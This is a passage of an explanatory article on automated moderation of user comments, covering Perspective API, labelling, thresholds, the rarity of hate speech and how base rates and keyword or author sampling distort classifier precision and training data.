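# Automated moderation of user comments: rare harmful categories and what classifiers learn from them

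## How does software decide whether a comment stays up?

Comment moderation means deciding which reader comments a website publishes, hides or removes. News sites long did it by hand, which is slow. In early 2017 a team at the New York Times was reading every comment before it appeared, about 11,000 a day, and the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. Fortune (2017) reported that many other publishers had given up on comments because paying people to keep out troublemakers took too much time and money.

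Software now does much of the sorting, usually with a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of text a category or a number. One of the best-documented classifiers for comments is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a small unit of Google, launched in February 2017. (An API is a service that other programs call over the web.) A site's software sends Perspective a comment and gets back numbers between 0 and 1 for qualities such as toxicity or threat. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew up around video games. The first testers were the Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia.

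The Times later tripled the number of articles with comments, according to a post on Google's blog by a Jigsaw product manager (Adams, 2018, *New York Times*). The service was free, and its use spread. In February 2021, Jigsaw (2021) announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day, which turned out to be the peak.

### The rule and the labels

Suppose a reader writes under an article about bus fares, "Only an idiot would pay that, and the mayor is a bigger one." The decision about this comment starts with a policy written beforehand. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other sites, advises publishers to write one before they change any other setting.

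A policy for human readers can simply ask for civility, but a classifier needs defined categories, and some of the common ones are easy to confuse. Toxicity is the broadest. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. "You obviously didn't read the article, so stop wasting everyone's time" would qualify for many readers, though it contains no swearing or name-calling. Offensive language is insulting or profane but does not attack a protected group, and the bus comment is a fair example. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. It can be worded politely, as in "People of that religion have no business living in this town."

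Researchers use the term "construct" for the category a classifier is meant to detect, as the policy or definition states it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They found that some mixed up two constructs by using the toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech, without mentioning the difference.

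People then have to turn the definition into examples. An annotator is a person, or a model standing in for one, who reads a comment and assigns it a label. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw hired annotators for Perspective's main model through Crowdflower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The comments came partly from the pages where Wikipedia's editors argue about articles. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also marked whether it was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity. Jigsaw used these answers to build the service's six finished attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The sexually explicit attribute was still experimental when Rieder and Skop wrote.

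Raters seldom all agree about a comment, so its label is the fraction of them who tagged it as toxic. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes copied from Perspective's documentation, three to ten raters review each comment, and one that six of ten raters tag as toxic gets a label of 0.6.

Jigsaw got a second set of labels from the Times, which handed over 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. The moderators had tagged rejected comments for their own purposes, and most rejections fell under a single tag, "inflammatory". Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the staff would have used finer tags had they known the tags would be used as training data. One of the models built on this archive estimates how likely a moderator is to reject a comment. This is different from estimating toxicity, since the Times also rejected comments for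 being incoherent or insubstantial.

### Training and testing a classifier

Developers use the labelled comments to train the software. The version of Perspective that Rieder and Skop studied first converts each word into a long list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable weights, then turns the sequence of lists into one score. During training, the program scores a labelled comment, measures the gap between the score and the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, so developers don't write rules for particular words. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then", in which certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

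*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that reads raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using a fixed vocabulary, because misspellings, emojis and deliberately disguised words defeat a system with a set word list. The researchers first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using about 4.6 billion comments and messages mixed with an equal share of ordinary web pages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. Perspective now covers 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Polish. For languages with few forum comments to learn from, Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments, so part of what the model learned about rudeness in those languages comes from comments originally written in English.

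To test a classifier, developers run it on labelled comments that they kept out of training and compare its flags with the labels. Lees and colleagues used 1.3 million such comments in twelve languages. For a smaller example, suppose a site tests its classifier on 10,000 comments, of which 200 truly belong to the category it wants to catch.

| | In the category | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
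| Flagged | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that belong to the category, here 150 of 300, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of comments in the category that the classifier flags, here 150 of 200, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, here 150 of 9,800, or about 1.5 percent. Moderators notice the low precision because half the flagged comments they review are harmless. The false positive rate affects people who write harmless comments. Low recall is harder for anyone at the site to notice because the 50 missed comments never enter the moderators' queue.

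All of these figures assume the test labels are correct, and they apply to real use only if the test comments resemble what people post. Perspective had this problem early on. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of a course for developers, reports that the toxicity model did well on its test data and that Jigsaw had also audited the raters' labels. Users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing words for race, religion or gender. A second audit traced this to the training set, where most comments with such words were toxic. People who abuse others online often name the group they are abusing, so the model had learned to treat a word like "gay" as evidence of toxicity.

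An artefact is a feature that goes with a label in the training data because of how someone gathered or labelled the data, not because it belongs to the construct the label is meant to capture. The central worry about classifiers for rare and serious categories is that they may learn artefacts instead of the construct and still pass their tests, because the test comments usually come from the same source as the training comments. Rarity makes this worse because developers with few true examples have to search for more, and each search method can introduce its own artefacts.

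### From score to action

Suppose the trained classifier scores the bus comment at 0.86. According to Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten readers would consider the comment toxic. The score does not measure severity, and Hartmann and colleagues question whether it measures toxicity at all. It affects the comment only once a site picks a threshold, the value above which the site acts.

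Coral, an open-source comment system that dozens of news publishers use, combines these steps. Coral's *Toxic Comments* describes an older version with a default threshold of 0.8. The bus comment scores 0.86, so the writer sees a warning and gets one chance to rephrase. If the writer drops "idiot" and the new score is below 0.8, the comment appears like any other. If the rephrased comment still scores too high, it stays off the page and goes to a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. The current version of Coral can also hold a comment for reasons that have little to do with its wording, such as moderators having recently rejected a large share of that person's comments.

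The right threshold depends partly on staffing. In an example from Perspective's documentation, a platform with few moderators publishes everything below 0.9 and holds the rest for review. A large publisher whose staff can read every comment might instead spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure. Many of these comments will be borderline, meaning that informed people applying the same rule disagree about them or that their scores lie near the threshold. Raising a threshold generally increases precision but lowers recall. The outcome also depends on which attribute the threshold applies to. The makers of the forum software Discourse give the example of a post in which someone swears while telling a friend that he loves him. At Discourse's default settings, Perspective's standard toxicity model flags the post, but the severe toxicity model does not.

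Sites differ most in how much they act on the score without human review. By default, a "toxic" label on Disqus does not affect whether a comment appears, but moderators can use it for triage, sorting comments so they can deal with the worst first. The Strict preset in Disqus' *Moderation settings* automatically deletes comments labelled toxic, and the company recommends it to publishers who want advertisers to regard them as safe. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against this kind of automated moderation, saying the models "make too many errors". Jigsaw could only advise, because the site chooses the threshold and the action. Few readers ever learn what those are.

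Two features of Perspective make its score a less reliable basis for deletion than the decimal places suggest. It scores each comment alone, without the article or the remark it answers, so a reply that quotes an insult to object to it is hard to distinguish from the insult. Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users stay on an older version, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so a site that had chosen a threshold of 0.8 could not be sure that the same comments would exceed it after an update.

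The last step is appeal, which a scoring service does not provide. Rieder and Skop list it among the things each site must decide to build. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms contest a removal, first through the platform's complaints system and then through an independent dispute body.

### Word lists, scorers and language models

The oldest automatic method, still in use, is a word list that holds or deletes any comment containing a listed term. Disqus gives publishers a ready-made list that they can edit. Anyone can see why a word list stopped a comment, which is harder with most classifiers. But a list catches friendly swearing as well as hostile, and it misses slurs with one letter changed and politely worded attacks on a religion.

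Perspective belongs to the next type, the supervised scorer, which learns from labelled examples. A supervised scorer can weigh words in combination, and it is fast. Perspective returns a score in about a tenth of a second. The weakness of this type is that training fixes the definition of what the model scores. A newspaper that wants to tolerate rudeness towards politicians but not towards other readers can move the threshold or switch attributes, but it cannot give the model a new definition without new labels and more training.

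A site can give the definition directly to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to respond to written instructions. The site writes its policy in ordinary prose, adds the comment, and asks whether the comment breaks the policy. Some developers have released versions built for this job, known as guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The site can change the rule in a few minutes by editing the text. Hartmann and colleagues consider this approach an improvement in one respect, because the prompt can include context that Perspective ignores. But they note that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

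The shift is well under way at Meta and elsewhere, and it has now displaced Perspective, which will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool", and offers publishers no help in moving to a replacement. In 2021, Rieder and Skop had asked what would happen to smaller news organisations if Google dropped the project. In its support thread, Discourse advises forums that run on its software to use its language-model triage, which each community can instruct in its own rules. One forum owner in the thread had tried this with an older, cheaper model, found it not good enough, and was still relying on Perspective.

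## How rare are harmful comments, and what does rarity do to accuracy?

In the previous section's worked example, 200 of 10,000 comments, or 2 percent, belonged to the category the site wanted to catch. For hate speech, the share is usually far smaller. Measuring this share, called the base rate, takes a lot of work because someone has to read thousands of ordinary comments to find a handful of hateful ones.

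In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited how Twitter, now called X, enforced its hateful conduct policy. They drew 540,000 original tweets from a copy of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in one 24-hour period in September 2022, which another team had saved about ten minutes after each one appeared. For each of eight languages and four countries where people mostly tweet in English, they took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a preference for those that had quickly attracted likes and replies. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under the policy Twitter had at the time, and the majority label was used. Their agreement was only moderate, so the first author also checked every tweet that any of the three had called hateful. About 80 percent of the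 hateful tweets were still online five months later.

The audit's base rates come from the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages. Of these, 706 were hateful, and 60 of those were violent, meaning they threatened a protected group or called for physical harm to it. On average across languages, 0.29 percent of tweets (about one in 340) were hateful and 0.025 percent (about one in 4,000) were violently hateful. Weighting each language by its number of tweets lowers the hateful share to 0.23 percent, because English has many tweets and a fairly low rate.

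Twitter is so large that this still amounted to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that someone who read 200 tweets a day, in the order they appeared, would see a hateful one every two days and a violent one every three weeks.

The share of tweets counted as hateful depends heavily on the definition. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which uses an earlier dataset drawn from the same day, also counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin. Of its 240,000 tweets, 0.7 percent were hateful. The figure for German was 1.0 percent, four times the audit's, and up to two thirds of those hateful tweets attacked political targets. Even under this wider definition, the share stayed below 2 percent in every language and country.

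### Higher rates in research, lower ones from platforms

Researchers mostly train and test classifiers on collections with a much larger share of harmful comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) gives the rates for several. In the reply threads of Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, raters called 7.6 percent of comments toxic. Personal attacks make up 10.9 percent of a set of Wikipedia discussions, and abuse makes up 16.2 percent of a set of Reddit threads. Researchers built two other collections by searching for conversations with hateful keywords, and hate speech makes up 23.6 percent of the one from Reddit and 43.3 percent of the one from Gab, another social network.

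Some of these figures are compatible with the audit. Toxicity is a much broader category than hate speech, so 7.6 percent of a news site's comments could well be toxic while 0.3 percent are hate speech. But the two keyword collections are labeled for hate speech, and their rates are roughly 80 and 150 times the audit's average. Testing a classifier on them gives it about the same share of hate speech as testing it on a site's comments after removing nearly all the harmless ones.

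Platforms' own figures are lower still, though most of them count something different. Facebook first disclosed how often users saw hate speech in 2020, when it accounted for 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views of content (Culliford, *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*, Reuters). A year later, Rosen (2021) put the figure at about 5 in 10,000 in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide* gives about 2 in 10,000 for the third quarter of 2023. YouTube (2021) announced that 0.16 to 0.18 percent of views went to videos that broke any of its rules. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube estimates this by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views, excluding spam. The estimate doesn't cover comments on the videos.

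The share of views that contain hate speech measures users' exposure reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much hate people write. It falls when a platform removes or demotes hateful posts early, even if people write as many as before. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for example, credits language models with cutting nudity and sexual activity from about 0.10 percent of Facebook views to under 0.08 percent in half a year. A classifier that screens new comments processes them before any are removed or demoted, so the relevant figure is the base rate of harmful comments among all those written, not their share of views.

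The figure also depends on whose judgement of hate speech the platform accepts. The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that Meta fails to recognise much of the hate speech users report, and that a tiny percentage can still mean billions of views.

Harmful comments can also surge in one place while their average prevalence stays low. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a jump in abuse and threats against American lawmakers after Meta had loosened its rules. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both statements could be true, because comments aimed at lawmakers are a tiny share of what people see on Meta's platforms.

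According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. This figure covers violations of all Meta's rules and excludes whatever Meta missed.

### From base rate to precision

The base rate matters because it largely determines how many of a classifier's flags are right. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N comments, bN belong to the category, and the classifier correctly flags a share r of them, which makes rbN correct flags. The other (1 − b)N comments are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags a share f of those, which makes f(1 − b)N wrong flags. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

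precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

It is often easier to work with the ratio of correct flags to wrong ones:

correct flags : wrong flags = b/(1 − b) × r/f

The first factor depends only on what people write, and for a rare category it is tiny. A developer can improve only the second, which depends on the classifier and its threshold.

At the audit's average rate, a million comments include 2,900 hateful ones. A classifier with 90 percent recall finds 2,610 of them. If its false positive rate is 5 percent, it also flags 49,855 of the 997,100 harmless comments, so about one flag in twenty is correct. The table compares this with three other cases, all with 90 percent recall.

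| In a million comments | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hateful | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 2,900 hateful | 5% | 2,610 | 49,855 | 5% |
| 2,900 hateful | 0.1% | 2,610 | 997 | 72% |
| 250 violent | 0.1% | 225 | 1,000 | 18% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier. Its precision would be 95 percent on a test set that is half hateful but 5 percent on a stream like Twitter's, even though it tells hateful and harmless comments apart equally well in both, with an r/f of 18. The test set has one harmless comment for each hateful one, so the classifier makes 18 correct flags for each wrong one. The stream has 344 harmless comments for each hateful one, so the ratio of correct to wrong flags falls to 18/344, or about one correct flag for every 19 wrong ones.

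Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent makes most flags correct for hate speech in general, but not for violent hate speech, which is less than a tenth as common. For half of its violent hate speech flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 4,400 harmless comments. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the classifier in the second row caught every hateful comment instead of 90 percent, its precision would rise only from 5.0 to 5.5 percent.

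A classifier's precision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing where the classifier was used. In the previous section's example, half of the classifier's flags were correct when 2 percent of comments were in the category. At 0.29 percent, with the same recall and false positive rate, one in eight would be correct. The base rate also differs between languages on the same platform. In the audit, 0.60 percent of French tweets were hateful, but only 0.11 percent of Portuguese ones were. With 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent in both languages, a classifier would have a precision of about 85 percent in French and 50 percent in Portuguese.

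A precision figure that pools many categories can hide low precision in a rare one. Meta reports that its enforcement precision across all rules was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Suppose removals for violent threats were 1 percent of the total and only 18 percent of them were correct, while 92 percent of all other removals were correct. Overall precision would still be about 91 percent. A platform can also reach high precision by acting only on the most obvious cases and leaving the others up.

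### Why accuracy and ROC curves look better than they should

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. On the million comments with 2,900 hateful ones, the classifier with the 5 percent false positive rate is 95 percent accurate, while a program that never flags anything is 99.7 percent accurate.

A less obvious problem is that the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard graph for comparing classifiers, does not reflect how rare hateful comments are. It plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Developers often summarize it by the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Recall is calculated only from hateful comments and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so the curve is the same on a test set that is half hateful as on a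 stream where one comment in 340 is hateful.

The scale of the graph makes this worse. Lowering the false positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises precision from 5 to 72 percent, but that whole change takes up only about a twentieth of the graph's width, at the far left edge.

Average precision, the main measure in both *HateDay* and the audit, does take rarity into account. The calculation starts with the comments sorted from highest score to lowest. At each hateful comment, it takes the share of comments so far that are hateful, and it then averages these shares. If the list has two hateful comments, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If harmless comments become ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, twenty of them come between the two hateful ones instead of two. The second hateful comment drops to 22nd place,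 and the average precision falls to about 0.55. A perfect ordering would score 1 at any base rate, while a random one scores roughly the base rate, which is about 0.003 for hateful tweets.

This sensitivity to rarity matters for the best-known result from *HateDay*. Tonneau and colleagues tested the same models on three kinds of material. Average precision averaged 87.2 percent on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, 40 percent on existing academic datasets, and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. For Perspective alone, in English, the figures were 95.1, 58.9 and 10.1 percent. The researchers conclude that academic tests greatly overestimate how well models work on a real platform.

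This is a valid warning to anyone choosing a classifier, but the drop has two causes that can't be separated using these numbers. Average precision would fall at a lower base rate even if the random tweets were no harder to classify. There is some evidence that they were harder. Models did better where academic datasets cover the groups that people there actually attack (a correlation of 0.76), while more labelled examples were not associated with better results. That correlation rests on only twelve languages and countries, though.

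### How the classifiers did on real tweets

For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues ran up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers in each language on the random tweets, without further training. They also ran Perspective, using its identity attack score, the attribute closest to hate speech. Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages. The last column of the table divides Perspective's average precision by the base rate, to show roughly how many times better it did than a random ordering.

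| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Base rate | Average precision | Times better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.31 | 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.28 | 90 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 60 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 60 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |

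The low scores have different explanations. Turkish has by far the worst result despite having the second-highest base rate, but Perspective was never built to support Turkish. English comes fifth despite having the most training data. Its low base rate explains part of this, since its margin over a random ordering is about the same as French's. Hate speech is rarest in Portuguese, yet Perspective performed best there relative to chance.

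All these figures are rough, because rarity makes a classifier hard to test as well as hard to use. Labelling the 30,000 English tweets took 90,000 individual judgements and turned up 58 hateful tweets, only one of them violent. If a classifier caught 52 of the 58, its measured recall would be 90 percent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 95 percent. One violent tweet is too few to give a meaningful recall for violent hate speech in English.

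The researchers found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. A lower threshold caught more hate but also flagged many harmless tweets, while a higher one flagged fewer harmless tweets but missed most of the hate. With the wider definition in *HateDay*, precision and recall were never both above 50 percent, even for the best model in each language or country.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since overtaken. They gave it a written definition of hate speech and one tweet at a time, and it answered 1 for hate or 0 for anything else. It reached high recall only at very low precision. The result comes from a single prompt, which probably encouraged over-flagging because it listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group among the signs of hate speech. Because the model gave only yes-or-no answers,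 there was also no threshold to raise afterwards to improve precision.

Most of the tweets wrongly flagged as hate speech were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary with hate speech, and on average they made up 38 percent of the tweets with the highest hate scores (the top 0.5 percent). They are also much more common than hate speech. *HateDay* reports 2.5 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones in French and 19 times as many in Portuguese.

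When hateful comments are rare, a classifier can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong in many of its flags. Suppose a million comments include 2,900 hateful ones and 20,000 offensive ones. A classifier catches 90 percent of the hateful comments, never flags a neutral one, and mistakes one offensive comment in ten for hate. Its false positive rate is 0.2 percent, but it flags 2,610 comments correctly and 2,000 wrongly, a precision of 57 percent. Adding more neutral comments to the test set would lower the false positive rate further but would not reduce the number of wrong flags.

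Some of the other mistakes involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others involved replies that might have been hateful, depending on the tweet they answered.

Even very explicit wording is weak evidence that a comment is harmful when the harmful category is rare enough. To check whether Twitter had been deleting the worst tweets within minutes, before anyone could save them, the researchers searched the whole day's record for nine phrases such as "death to Jews", in four languages. They read all 90 matches and found only five that were really violent hate speech, so a list of the most extreme phrases they could think of was wrong 17 times out of 18. Finding those five in the record suggests that Twitter removed little in the first ten minutes.

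### How a poor classifier can still be a useful ranker

Although no threshold worked well, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. In a million comments with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 3.2 percent would be 32,000 comments, about 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting all 32,000 would remove about 21 non-hateful comments for each hateful one. A moderator who read them instead would find nearly 16 times as many hateful comments as in 32,000 picked at random, which would include only about 93.

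The two results are compatible because automatic deletion and triage have different requirements. To delete comments automatically, a site needs a threshold score above which nearly everything is hateful. No such threshold exists, because harmless comments are so numerous that even the 3 percent of them with unusually high scores far outnumber all the hateful ones. Triage only requires hateful comments to come earlier in the queue than most others, and the typical hateful tweet outscored about 97 percent of all tweets, a result that would also look excellent on an ROC curve.

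Wrong flags also do less harm in triage. A moderator spends a little time reviewing the harmless comment and can leave it up, whereas automatic deletion would take it down.

Triage requires much more reviewing if a platform wants to find nearly all hateful posts. Under the wider definition in *HateDay*, catching more than 80 percent of hateful tweets meant reviewing at least 10 percent of all tweets, which in English would have been 5.1 million a day. Reviewing 1 percent caught between 20 and 40 percent of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. These estimates apply to public models that use only the text. A platform's own models may do better because they can also use a person's history, the surrounding conversation and reports from other users.

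Tonneau and colleagues also examined the hateful tweets that the best model ranked outside its top 1 percent. In ten of the twelve languages and countries, these tweets included a larger share of attacks on political groups than hate speech overall, and a larger share of tweets that the three annotators had not all called hateful. A moderator working from the top of the queue would therefore see much less of the hate speech that people disagree about than of the kind they readily agree on.

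## Where do the training examples of a rare category come from?

Labeling random comments is a very expensive way to get training examples of a rare category. At the Twitter audit's base rate of 0.29 percent, annotators would have to label about 34,500 random comments to find 100 hateful ones. To find 100 violently hateful comments, at 0.025 percent, they would have to label about 400,000. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports paying about $5,000 to have three online workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or 52 cents a tweet. At that price, finding the 100 hateful comments would cost about $18,000, and finding the 100 violently hateful ones more than $200,000.

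Because positives, meaning comments that belong to the category, are rare, dataset builders search for them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six frequently cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. Abusive comments made up between 10 and 58 percent of each dataset. Some builders had started with a random sample and added comments that were likely to be abusive. Others had started by searching for particular words or pages, which largely determined what the comments were about. Any such method can introduce an artefact, because the comments it collects have something in common besides being abusive.

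### Searching for words

The most common shortcut is to read only comments that contain certain words. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million comments contain the name of a religious group, and 3 percent of those are hateful. Reading all 10,000 turns up 300 hateful comments, one for every 33 labels instead of one for every 345. The builder uses these as positives and adds 300 harmless comments drawn at random from the whole platform as negatives. Only about 1 percent of harmless comments contain the name, so about 3 of the 300 negatives contain it.

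| | Comments with the name | Hateful ones among them | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the platform | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| In the training set | about 303 | 300 | 99% |

Every label in this training set is correct, but 99 percent of the comments that contain the group's name are hateful. A program that flagged every comment with the name, and nothing else, would classify 597 of the 600 examples correctly. On the platform, it would flag 9,700 harmless comments along with the 300 hateful ones, and it would miss hate that doesn't mention the group by name. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Moderation* that commercial moderation services often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

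The problem arises because the builder collected the positives and negatives in different ways. If the negatives had been harmless comments that also contain the name, the name would appear in all 600 examples and would not help the classifier tell hateful comments from harmless ones. But the training set would have no examples of hate without the name.

Collecting examples by keyword can link the abusive label to a particular topic. In 2016, Waseem and Hovy published a dataset of about 16,000 tweets, which they had collected by searching for terms likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators. The dataset was the most widely used one for detecting abuse when Wiegand and colleagues ranked its words by how strongly each was associated with the abusive label. "Commentator" came first, "football" third and "announcer" fourth. In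 another Twitter dataset, sampled almost at random, the top ten words were all insults, slurs and swear words.

A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets flagged 70 percent of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5 percent were abusive. In another dataset, "Hollywood" was among the best predictors of abuse because the antisemitic comments often claimed that Jews control the media. In a third, built from Facebook pages on heated topics, common Arabic first names were correlated with abuse.

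These datasets came from different sites, which could account for some of the differences between them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of the site from that of the sampling method. From the same collections, they drew both random samples and topic-based samples, which were comments containing words such as "immigration" or "feminism". They compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The site made more difference than the sampling method. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 66 percent with random samples and 52 percent with topic-based ones. On news comments from Civil Comments, it was 34 percent with random samples and 29 percent with topic-based ones.

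Searching by topic did not reliably find more abuse. In the Wikipedia collection, it lowered the share of abusive comments from 9.5 to 6.2 percent. But Razo and Kübler could search only within collections that others had already gathered, which is a much milder test than searching all of Twitter for a few quarrels.

Builders can search for slurs and swear words instead of topics. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted the posts in three Twitter datasets that contained at least one of 1,532 slurs or 298 swear words. The percentages in the table follow from their counts.

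| Dataset | How the builders found tweets | Abusive tweets with a listed word | Offensive tweets with one | Harmless tweets with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Searched for slurs, then added other tweets by the same users | 98% | over 99% | 96% |
| Founta | Drew a random sample, then favoured slurs, swearing and negative sentiment | 54% | 87% | 8% |
| AbuseEval | Searched for indirect phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 26% | 41% | 6% |

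In the Founta data, a slur or swear word is a strong clue to the label, much like the group's name in the example above. It is a weaker clue in the Davidson data, because the harmless tweets came from the same search as the hateful ones and nearly all contain a listed word too. That search also left Davidson with only 22 hateful tweets without a listed word, far too few for a classifier to learn to recognize such hate.

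The table also shows that, in all three datasets, offensive tweets contain these words more often than abusive ones do. A search for slurs therefore brings in many tweets from the wrong category. Davidson et al. used a lexicon of hate terms to collect tweets, and only 6 percent of the tweets in their dataset were hate speech, while 77 percent were offensive but not hateful.

Some researchers change the proportions again afterwards. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes resampling Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments until 30 percent of the training examples and 50 percent of the test examples were toxic. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022), by Bose, Aletras and colleagues, used three standard datasets in which hate made up 27, 42 and 54 percent of the examples. They attribute many of the misleading links that classifiers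 learn between words and labels to keyword sampling. Their example is a model that classified "Genocide is never ok" as hate.

### Known offenders and past decisions

Another way to find abuse is to collect comments from people who have posted it before. When Jigsaw and its partners gathered the Wikipedia comments, they added more from users blocked for personal attacks. The risk is that the examples reflect a few people's habits, such as their favorite subjects, spelling and repeated phrases, rather than the whole category.

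Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the extreme case of a few accounts supplying most of the hateful examples. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) looked up who had written the tweets that were still available in late 2018. One account had written 44 percent of the sexist tweets (40 percent in another passage of the paper), and another had written 96 percent of the racist ones. Together they had written about 65 percent of all the tweets labelled hateful. Wiegand and colleagues, working with a fuller copy, found that one account had written 99 percent of the racist tweets and two had written over 70 percent of the sexist ones.

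With so few authors, a classifier can score nearly as well by recognising the authors as by recognising hate. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that flagged only tweets from the two most prolific accounts would reach an F1 of 87 percent. When they kept all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, the two leading methods of the time scored below 44 percent, compared with reported scores of over 90.

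Outsiders usually can't check which examples came from the same people, because most published datasets leave out usernames. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of one competition for this information about its tweets. The organisers declined, citing privacy law and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language and not users.

News sites have a cheaper source of examples in the decisions their moderators have already made. The New York Times, for example, gave Jigsaw an archive of such decisions. Moderators also reject comments for reasons other than abuse, so a classifier trained on their decisions to find abuse learns to flag those comments too. The training data also includes only comments on articles that editors chose to open for comment.

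Few researchers have access to this kind of material. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (2021), which presents a dataset of news comments labelled by moderators, lists only a handful of earlier public datasets from news outlets. Publishing such a dataset safely requires the site's approval and often a change to its privacy policy. Much of the research therefore uses tweets and Wikipedia discussions, so a newspaper that adopts the resulting classifier is applying it to comments that differ in style and topic from those it was trained on.

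### Threats, copies and invented examples

The rarest categories can have only a few hundred training examples. In 2018 Jigsaw released 159,571 labelled Wikipedia comments for a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. According to the documentation for TensorFlow, a software library that distributes the data, a comment is labelled "threat" if a majority of annotators marked it as one. Only 478 comments, or 0.3 percent, have this label, even though the collection includes extra comments from blocked users. The separate test set has 211 threats among nearly 64,000 comments.

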